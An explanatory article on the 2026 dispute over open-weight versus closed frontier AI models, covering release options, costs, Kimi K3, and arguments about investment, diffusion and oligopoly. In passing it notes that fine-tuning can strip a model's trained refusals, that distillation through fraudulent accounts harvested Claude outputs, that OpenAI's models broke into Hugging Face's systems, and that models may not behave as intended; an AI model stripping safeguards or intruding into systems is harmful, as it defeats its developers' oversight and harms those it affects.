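# Open and closed frontier AI models: diffusion, incentives to invest, and the risk of oligopoly

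## What open and closed release mean, and how the dispute arose

Some companies that build the most capable AI models publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Others keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own computers and sell access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese companies have published weights for theirs. People in the industry had argued for years over which practice serves the public better. The argument became much more intense in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best closed ones.

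In this dispute, the frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of a given level of capability to more users, firms and countries. A company can advance the frontier without any diffusion if it keeps its best model to itself, and a model that only matches last year's best can still reach a million people who had nothing like it.

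### What a download gives that an API does not

A language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The numbers store much of what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model.

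Customers of a closed model use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model, but they never get the file. The model runs on someone else's computers, and the company that provides access can record each request, refuse some of them, raise the price, swap in a newer version or close the account. This position can also help with safety. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues against restrictions on open models, but points out that the owner of an API sees payment signals and patterns of queries long before any regulator can.

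Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on a machine with no internet connection and keep their data on site. They can use the same version for years, study its internal workings, or train it further on their own material (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading X-rays or Estonian contracts, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, without the developer's knowledge.

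Other developers can copy some of a closed model's capability through its API, even though the weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer sends another developer's strong model a great many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Stout cites this to show that illicit access to American models is already widespread.

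A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot reverse publication. It can delete its own download page, but not the copies other people have made, and anyone with a copy can easily make more. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can quickly patch or withdraw the model. If the model is open, the company can publish a better version but cannot make people switch to it.

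### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a longer range of choices. From the most guarded to the most generous, a developer can:

- keep the model for its own staff, for research or to help build the next one;
- admit selected partners or customers, as OpenAI did in 2020, when would-be users of its GPT-3 model had to apply and wait;
- open an API to anyone who pays, the usual arrangement for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models;
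- publish the weights under a restrictive licence, which lets people download the model but rules out certain uses or certain users;
- publish the weights under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets people do nearly anything with them, including sell the result;
- publish the training code and the data along with the weights, which is full open source.

Release terms vary between companies and among a single company's models, so it is safer to call a particular model "open" than a whole company. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, notes that DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM came out under MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses, but that a business needs written permission to use MiniMax M2.7, another Chinese model. Alibaba long sold its largest Qwen models only through its own cloud, according to Interconnects'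 *Kimi K3*. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of less capable models and reserve their best for paid access.

Most downloadable AI models are not open source, though many people call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most developers don't meet the data requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required information about training data. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold it, because the choice of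 data is among the hardest parts of a good model to copy, and a legal one, because much of the text is under copyright. One exception is a Swiss national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

The missing data matters to a cautious buyer. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users of such models "might not know what's in there". It matters to competitors too. A rival that downloads an open-weight model can sell it the next day and build on it, but the rival gets only part of the knowledge behind the model and would still need its own data, engineers and computers to train a successor from scratch.

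### What training, copying and running cost

Developers spend heavily to train a frontier model before anyone uses it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and frontier developers have used far more computing power since. Training is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same amount whether ten people use the model or a billion.

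Copying a model costs almost nothing once its weights are public, even if training it took a very large investment. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computers, put K3 on four of its machines the day after the weights were released. Each machine needed its own full copy, and all four downloads finished in about 32 minutes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The dispute over incentives starts from this gap between copying and training costs, because a seller who did not pay for the training can charge a price that would ruin the developer who did.

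Running the model is a separate expense, so "free to download" does not mean "free to use". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the network is divided into 896 blocks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses only 16 experts, so the calculation involves about 104 billion parameters. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At roughly four bits per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, and Hyperstack measured the actual file at 1.56 terabytes.

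K3 needs more memory than any ordinary computer has. HP sells a desktop machine for AI work with 748 gigabytes of memory, starting at $132,000 (Leong 2026, *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*), but K3 needs more than twice that much. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, K3 barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300, a server with eight of the company's high-end AI chips. With the slightly older B200, it needs at least sixteen chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that B300 servers sell for up to $3.4 million in China, where American export rules bar their sale, and puts the markup at five to six times, which implies a price of about $600,000 in the United States.

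Renting chips is cheaper than buying them. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use, at a rate that lets the provider take the machines back when it needs them. The set-up could handle at most 49 requests at a time. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 chips or more for serving many users efficiently.

Smaller open models need less hardware. Willison (2026), whose *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* covers K3's release, had earlier expected that two $10,000 Apple desktops could run its predecessor, the 595-gigabyte Kimi K2.5. But only companies, universities and governments with money for hardware can directly use the weights of a model as large as K3. Everyone else reaches it through an API, as they would a closed model, though the API's host need not be the developer. On release day Willison counted seven hosts for K3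 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the release of the weights had not yet made K3 cheaper for ordinary customers.

### From OpenAI's founding to Kimi K3

OpenAI, now closely associated with closed AI, initially promised openness but retreated from it over several years. When its founders announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and released it only that November. In March 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise the money that larger models would need. It released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, without making the weights available to download. When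 GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI would not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Closed developers still give these as their two main reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each one influences their decisions.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, took the opposite approach in February 2023, when it offered the weights of a model called Llama to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had put the files on a public file-sharing network, so anyone could download them. That July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. For two years Llama was what most people meant by open AI models, until Meta moved away from open weights for its strongest models.

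By then the lead in open models had passed to China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, under the MIT licence. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI had shown the first well-known one only four months earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether cheap models would reduce demand for its chips. Interconnects attributes R1's success to DeepSeek turning to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

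Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed, but the model attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* (Interconnected and Interconnects are separate publications). Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, still classes those terms as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

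Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 (Scientific American dates it a day later). In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models on sale, but beat most of the others. Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut open models' lag behind closed ones to perhaps three to five months. Within three days, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions.

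At that point nobody outside Moonshot had the weights. The company had promised them by 27 July, and on 25 July the download page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, still showed a countdown (*Kimi-K3*, 2026). Moonshot posted the files there on 27 July. For the eleven days before that, K3 was a closed model with a release date, and much of the public argument about it took place during that time. Stout, writing on 23 July, described its parameters as publicly available four days before they were released.

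The licence has caused confusion as well. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported a modified MIT licence. K2 had one, but K3's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, names a new licence, the Kimi K3 License. Under a clause quoted by Willison, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. A company that runs K3 for its own purposes should owe nothing. K3 is therefore an open-weight model whose licence is too restrictive to count as open source, whatever Moonshot discloses about its data. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" in its own materials and does not claim that it is open source.

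Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, responded that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress at the frontier. Then on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Interconnects had already looked at K3 and concluded that distillation could account for at most a small part of its quality. Ball's complaint needs different evidence from Kratsios's, because it is about open-weight models in general and would apply even if Moonshot had never sent a request to Claude.

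Ball's complaint raises three questions that evidence can help answer. Does a market with only closed models tend toward oligopoly, with so few sellers that each can influence prices and terms? Does open release weaken investment at the frontier by limiting what the companies that fund it can charge? And what are the benefits and harms of diffusion, given that a hospital barred from sending its records abroad and a criminal who wants a model that refuses nothing can both use the same download?

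## The arguments: does open release speed AI up or slow it down?

Much of the confusion in July 2026 came from the word "accelerationist", because AI progress has two speeds. Someone who wants to accelerate the frontier wants stronger models sooner. Someone who wants to accelerate diffusion wants existing capability in more hands, and may not much mind when the next record falls. Open release could speed up one and slow down the other, so two people who both call themselves accelerationists can reasonably disagree about it. The two camps make roughly these claims:

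| | Critics of open release | Supporters of open release |
|---|---|---|
| **Open release and the frontier** | Slows it, because free rivals cut the profits that pay for the next model | Speeds it up, because developers can build on each other's work |
| **Open release and diffusion** | Adds little speed, and gives criminals the same access as everyone else | Speeds it up, because entry costs less and users can adapt the model |
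| **Closed release and the frontier** | Speeds it up, because a lead earns money for more training | Weakens the competition that pushes developers to improve |
| **Closed release and diffusion** | Spreads finished products quickly, and the seller can watch for misuse | Leaves users dependent on a few suppliers' prices and rules |

Few people in the dispute accept every argument on one side. For example, one of the best-known supporters of open models thinks the critics are right about the frontier.

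### Ball's argument that open weights slow the frontier

Dean Ball published the post that started the quarrel on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3. It has six points, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reprints them all. Ball calls K3 a very good model whose quality distillation cannot explain away, doubts that it is cheap to run, and is surprised that the Chinese government allows companies to publish models this strong. The claim about deceleration comes third and takes only a few sentences. With the implicit steps written out, it goes like this:

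1. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and developers pay for it from profits or from investors who expect profits.
2. When an open-weight model comes close to the frontier, customers have an alternative, so sellers of closed models must accept lower margins.
3. Lower margins, or the expectation of them, deter capital expenditure (capex), which means spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.
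4. The frontier advances more slowly when that spending falls.
5. Open-weight models therefore slow the frontier, which is what Ball means by "inherently decelerationist".

Ball explained the second step more fully in a June essay, which Willison (2026) quotes. Ball argued that a closed model earns its best margins in the few months after release, before rivals catch up, and that its developer has to recover its costs in that period. The essay was a complaint about government delays to new models, which shorten the period by making it start later. Competition from an open model also shortens it, by making it end sooner.

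Readers objected that open models obviously spread AI faster. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball replied by distinguishing adoption from development. Ball considers open and closed models about equally good for adoption, but thinks open ones slow development significantly. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, answered that putting AI to work on real problems is also a form of acceleration. Ball conceded that open models may speed things up in the short term, but stood by the long-term argument about capital. Chilson's objection does not refute any of the argument's five steps, because it only disputes which kind of speed matters.

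Ball works for OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models, and many people read the post as advocacy for the company. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. But Ball held much the same view before taking the job. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an Interconnects interview by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Ball called open weights an "insurance policy" against government control of AI, and said a world of commoditised models, so alike that buyers choose on price, would be "really bleak". Ball's employer is a good reason to check the post's premises carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

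The post's fifth point caused a separate dispute. Ball predicted that the Trump administration would discourage Chinese models by having agencies issue vague warnings that would scare off regulated companies without a formal ban. David Sacks, a White House adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules that keep competitors out. Ball replied that this was a forecast and that "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" was not a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

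In a longer clarification, which Mowshowitz also reprints, Ball stood by essays from 2024 that urged America to lead in open-source AI. Ball now thinks the world is approaching, but has not reached, a point where the security risks of publishing frontier weights become too severe. This is a second reason for caution about open weights, independent of the argument about money.

### Does cheaper AI mean less investment?

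In Interconnects, Lambert, who used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote that Ball "is right." He argues that the money would shrink because closed developers would have smaller profits to put into their next models, and because investors would expect less from these companies in the long run, making later fundraising harder. He expects this to delay the most transformative systems but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

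Lambert welcomes the delay because he thinks it would give people more time to deal with new capabilities and let more of them influence how AI develops. He also doubts that any single company could control such a technology safely. He expects open weights to speed up diffusion by lowering the price of a given level of performance, but he adds a qualification that supports Ball's argument. He sees the main promise of open models as letting nearly every business build its own specialised systems, which takes far longer than buying a finished tool from a closed developer. If closed models get too far ahead in the meantime, being able to customise a weaker one may not be worth much.

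Kristian Stout rejects the third step, that lower margins reduce investment, and points to Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Linux became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from data, distribution and applications rather than the operating system. Businesses often support a free product because it increases demand for something else they sell, a strategy known as commoditising a complement. Chip makers, for example, gain from free models because people need chips to run them.

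Linux shows that a costly technology can survive without anyone selling it, but it is less clear whether the same arrangement could pay for frontier training. In the interview, Lambert doubted it because nobody has ever given away a complement that cost a trillion dollars to make. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source software runs mostly on the labour of engineers, who can choose to contribute it, while training a model also requires hardware and energy that somebody has to buy. He adds that if the claims of distillation are correct, open models rely largely on work that closed developers have paid for. In that case, a cut in closed developers' spending would eventually slow open models too.

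One possible sponsor, China, is large enough. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that China is commoditising a complement on a national scale, because cheap AI will raise demand for robots and other physical goods in which Chinese industry is strong. Stout separately doubts that China is dumping models below cost to ruin competitors, because a laboratory that gives its weights away could hardly recover its losses later by raising the price. Thompson's argument weakens this objection, since a country might recover those losses by selling robots.

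Stout also argues that Ball cannot consistently claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. But the two claims are compatible, because a model's value to its users differs from what its developer can collect from them. For illustration, suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs until an open model matches it. If that takes a year, the developer makes $2 billion. If it takes five months, the developer loses $5 billion, even though customers value the frontier just as highly. Ball also wrote that open weights "deter" capex, which is weaker than saying they eliminate it.

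A different pair of Ball's statements is in tension. Ball says that Chinese companies publish their weights partly because very few people would pay for a sub-frontier Chinese model, and that K3 may not be cheap to run because it uses so many tokens. If customers care that much about having the best model, and K3 saves them little, then it should do only limited damage to the prices of Claude and GPT. Ball could reply that people who would never pay Moonshot might still use its model for free, or through an American host. That may be true, but the size of the effect then depends on how good the free model is and how much a finished task costs with it, and the post has no figures for either.

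Stout's account of the market also leaves out how customers' choices affect future models. He writes that if customers leave the frontier for something cheaper, the market has decided that the premium is not worth the price. But these customers are choosing between models that already exist. A company that saves money by switching to K3 has no reason to consider whether its choice leaves a developer unable to train the next model, even if the company would have liked to use that model. [The economic theory of investment deals with this problem formally](#).

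Thompson disputes the second step for a different reason. Free weights save a company the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it, and K3 may be only slightly cheaper to run. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, against K3's $3 and $15. On output alone, K3 loses its price advantage once it needs twice as many tokens for the same job, and Stratechery cites reports that it needs significantly more tokens. Thompson treats the answer as the commodity, because customers want the right answer and don't care how many tokens it took.

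In a commodity market everyone charges about the same price, and profits go to whoever can produce most cheaply. Thompson imagines three suppliers that can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers who want 25 units at $20. The price settles near $20, so the cheapest supplier earns $10 a unit, or $100 in all, the second earns $50, and the third earns nothing. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have the lowest costs. They offer each level of capability months before anyone else, use that time to make it cheaper to serve, and can use their best models to do so. They also collect data from use, and customers tend to stay with their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. On this view, their prices in July were high mainly because chips were scarce, and they could charge less and still do well.

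The example leaves out the cost of training, which is what worries Ball. If each supplier had spent $150 before producing anything, even the cheapest would lose money. Thompson answers that revenue from running models will grow faster than training costs, so developers can make up in volume what they lose on price. This is a forecast about demand, and it may be right. He also believes that American developers serve their models more cheaply, but he gives no cost figures to support this.

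Mowshowitz adds that open release also lets every developer build on what the others have done, which the five steps leave out. Interconnects traces one such case, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text. In late 2024, researchers published a method called Gated Delta Networks, which built on earlier work called Mamba. By mid-2026, K3 used a related method, as did recent models from Alibaba and others. A company could publish research like this while keeping its weights to itself. Thompson's example does involve weights. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, relied on Chinese open models to get its own model through the early stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

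The start-up's case shows a developer catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks that open release helped advance the frontier in the past, but that the loss of financial reward would probably outweigh this benefit if every frontier developer had to publish its weights. No such rule exists now. Some developers publish their weights and others sell access to their models, so Ball's mechanism and Mowshowitz's can both operate, and whether open release speeds AI up or slows it down depends on which is stronger.

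### Would the state end up paying?

Ball's fourth point is that if open-weight models dominate, one probable outcome is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure because nobody can make a business of it. Ball says China proposes exactly this. As further evidence, Ball recalls that a surprising number of accelerationists lobbied the White House for a federally funded data centre with a price in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have trained models there at a subsidy and then given them away.

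The conclusion does not follow from the argument about investment. If sales no longer pay for frontier training, the state or somebody else might pay, or the frontier might simply slow down. Ball and Lambert had discussed other funders in their Interconnects interview. Lambert suggested a philanthropist, or a consortium of large companies that could not afford a model alone. Ball added sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, and described the result as "a socialist outcome" that was "not communism". Ball disliked that prospect too, but the July post omits these possibilities.

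Stout objects to the economics as well. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop people from using. Private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software that fits this description. Ball claims never to have met an advocate of open weights who doesn't concede that the state will end up providing AI. Stout doesn't concede it, and Lambert, who accepts the claim about deceleration, thinks the comparison with communism was a poor one.

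Even so, supporters of open models worry about who will pay for them. Lambert told Ball that if everything were open, AI would not be sustainable or meaningfully lift the economy, and that he didn't know how to fund the open models he wanted to see.

### The case against a few closed suppliers

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies responded to talk of restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's later copy includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter and counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

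The signatories make three arguments against concentration. They argue that competition between developers spreads to cloud services, chips and applications, and lowers costs. They want business customers to be able to keep their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on one provider. And they warn that a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". Attackers can breach a closed system, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This last argument would hold even if closed models were cheap, because it concerns how many people depend on the same few systems.

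The argument about competition is in tension with Ball's. The signatories advise organisations to keep frontier models for problems that really need them and to use cheaper, specialised models for everything else. That other work is a large source of revenue for a company that sells frontier models. The signatories are therefore promising customers much the same fall in spending that Ball expects to deter investment, and they do not explain what would then pay for frontier training. They do ask policymakers to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tools. This resembles the subsidy Ball complained about, though they do not say how large it should be.

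Most of the signatories also have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, and Artzi observes that it benefits when many smaller customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Microsoft sells software that closed developers may come to compete with, and Thompson thinks access to good open models would help such companies withstand that competition. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, also signed.

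Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that they stand to gain from tougher scrutiny of open models, and Artzi thinks open models undermine their valuations. Despite that headline, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", and the company signed the letter within days. Ball's post is therefore not a reliable indication of OpenAI's official position.

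Open release can also increase concentration. In October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough for people to run on their own computers, before a rival such as Stability did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) quotes it. Altman was relying on the mechanism that Ball describes, in which a free model drives away investment, but he expected it to hurt newcomers. A rich developer can give away a weaker model, keep its best one closed, and end up with fewer challengers.

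### Free yeomen and the argument for waiting

The letter is mostly about what businesses need. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a case based on what individuals need. Alexander writes that only an open-weight model can belong to its user, because the user of a closed one has temporary access under a company's rules. If AI becomes essential to life, this could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer who owned the land he worked, so he did not need a lord's permission to earn a living.

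The comparison fits small models better than it fits one as large as K3, which most people could only rent. They could still choose among hosts, and no single host could withdraw the model from everyone.

Alexander belongs to the loose community worried about superintelligent AI, which some supporters of open weights suspect of leading the opposition. He reports that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral, as he has. He accepts that nobody can permanently align an open model (ensure that it acts as people intend), because anyone can retrain it. But nobody yet knows how to align closed models either. If closed developers learn how, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones, and he thinks those developers could use that time to warn people and prepare defences.

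He worries more about human misuse, but expects governments to act after the first serious incident. A wave of hacking that costs billions, or an AI-assisted anthrax attack that kills two people, would lead to a ban long before anything worse became routine. Campaigning for a ban now, he argues, would use up political goodwill and fail anyway, because open weights have strong and sincere supporters. He doubts that open weights will last, but thinks their benefits are large enough that their defenders should get a chance to prove him wrong.

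This plan needs a small disaster to come before a large one. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack while AI makes attackers only slightly more dangerous. The reaction to the small disaster also has to prevent the large one. A government can forbid new releases, but the people most likely to cause the large disaster could already have a copy of the last model released.

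### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the "most prominent holdout". In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the real threats, because those who want to misuse AI are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

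His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. This risk does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will not behave as intended. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, because developers can hardly enforce safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a model after release.

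Amodei proposes three measures: tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to deliver.

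Alexander found this statement ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he thinks Amodei left readers to work out what should happen then. That is a little unfair, since Amodei proposes testing before release and says the results should settle whether open models are riskier. But he does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. If the tests count what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, the strongest open models might never pass, and a testing rule would become a ban on them. Amodei does mention research, some of it Anthropic's, that might make open models safer.

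Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the first two measures. Both would probably lengthen the lag between closed and open models, giving Anthropic more time to charge for its lead. Amodei writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. The measures would still have that effect, though they could be justified on the security grounds he gives.

### Why people who want slower progress disagree

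Someone who wants the frontier to advance more slowly could reasonably favour either open or closed release. With only a few closed developers, a government knows whom to inspect and hold responsible. Artzi notes that regulation and certification are easier with a stable group of large companies, and that Hugging Face had a company to turn to when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. According to Willison, the AI company employees who asked in July for the means to pace AI development were worried about competitive pressure. A few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can.

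The opposite strategy is to let competition from open models deprive the AI race of funding. Lambert hopes for this, but he also wants closed models to stay several months ahead so that people first encounter new dangers in a system that somebody controls. These wishes conflict if open models compete too well, because a developer that cannot profit from its lead has little reason to pay for one.

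Accelerationists are divided in a similar way. Ball suspects that many of them like open weights because no government can effectively control such models, which makes AI as a whole harder to regulate. Mowshowitz thinks that many mainly want to accelerate their own companies and products, which benefit from a cheap model whether or not frontier AI advances.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. He worried, though, that over the longer term openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities would tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months making a system safe and still be first, but one with a three-month lead cannot. If winning requires skipping every precaution that takes time, a careful developer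 will lose. Bostrom saw less of a problem with openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

His argument concerns the leading developer's spare time, not the speed of progress. Open models could reduce the money available for training, as Ball expects, and narrow the gap between competitors. The frontier would then advance more slowly, but the leading developer would have less time to stop and check its work, so the slowdown would not bring the safety that some people want from it.

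How much this matters depends on who can turn a published model into a better one. In a footnote, Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined advanced AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier developer. Progress turned out to require enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but cannot train its successor. Open release therefore makes the race closer mainly among companies that already have the chips to compete.

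## Economic theory: why a market of closed models may end with few firms

Economists who study the AI market usually start their explanation of oligopoly with the cost of training, because only a limited number of companies can earn it back from the same customers. Supporters of open weights often attribute oligopoly to closed release instead.

### Natural monopoly

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and then 1 cent answering each request. If it answers 100 billion requests, its average cost is 2 cents. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the requests has an average cost of 11 cents. The bigger company could charge 5 cents, make a large profit and still drive the smaller one out of business. *Natural Monopoly*, a textbook chapter, gives the general rule that average cost falls as sales grow when a firm has a large fixed cost and a constant marginal cost.

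A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. According to the textbook chapter *Regulating Natural Monopolies*, this happens when average cost keeps falling as output rises, up to the level that meets all demand. Water supply is the usual example, since laying a second set of pipes under the same street would add a lot of cost without providing more water.

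*Economic Foundations*, an essay on natural monopoly theory, explains that the real barrier to challengers is sunk cost, not the size of the established firm by itself. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by putting its assets to another use. An AI developer that gives up can rent out its data centre, but it cannot recover what it spent training a model that no longer sells. A challenger therefore has to worry that the established company will cut its price once the challenger has spent the money.

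### What pushes the AI market toward few firms

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a researcher at Cornell, applied these ideas to AI. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), their first version, appeared when GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. It described forces that "point towards natural monopoly" and suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading developers like public utilities. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gave a fuller and less certain account.

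The economic argument begins with economies of scale, the fall in average cost as sales grow. It also includes economies of scope, which arise because one model can edit text, plan a holiday and look for errors in code. A company that already has a general model can enter a new line of business for the comparatively small cost of adapting it.

Newcomers also have to compete for scarce inputs. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year over fifteen years. Spending grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips became cheaper. Good training text is running short, which favours companies with large amounts of their own data, such as Google and Meta. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software. Developers can fill some of the gap with model-generated text, but this takes more computing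 power. Skilled researchers want to work where the computers and other skilled researchers are, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

Korinek and Vipra worry mainly about tipping, in which a market with many competitors ends up with only one or a few. Digital platform markets tipped after years of losses, which investors funded because each hoped to back the survivor. AI lacks one cause of tipping, because a ChatGPT user gains little from other users, whereas people join a social network because their friends are there. But the paper identifies other forces that could have a similar effect. Users tend to stay with what they know, and their data can help improve the next model, although the paper treats this data as a minor source of quality. It also cites the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that extra data can help lagging firms more than leaders if the value of additional data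 falls quickly enough.

An intelligence feedback loop would be a stronger force toward concentration. The developer with the best model would use it to build the next one faster than its rivals could, so its lead would grow with each generation. In the extreme case, a developer whose model could improve itself without human help would leave all its rivals behind. This depends on further progress not becoming too difficult too quickly.

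The same paper also contains strong evidence against concentration. By November 2024, sixteen developers had a model that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, which ranks models by users' votes between two models' answers. The top models were so close that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

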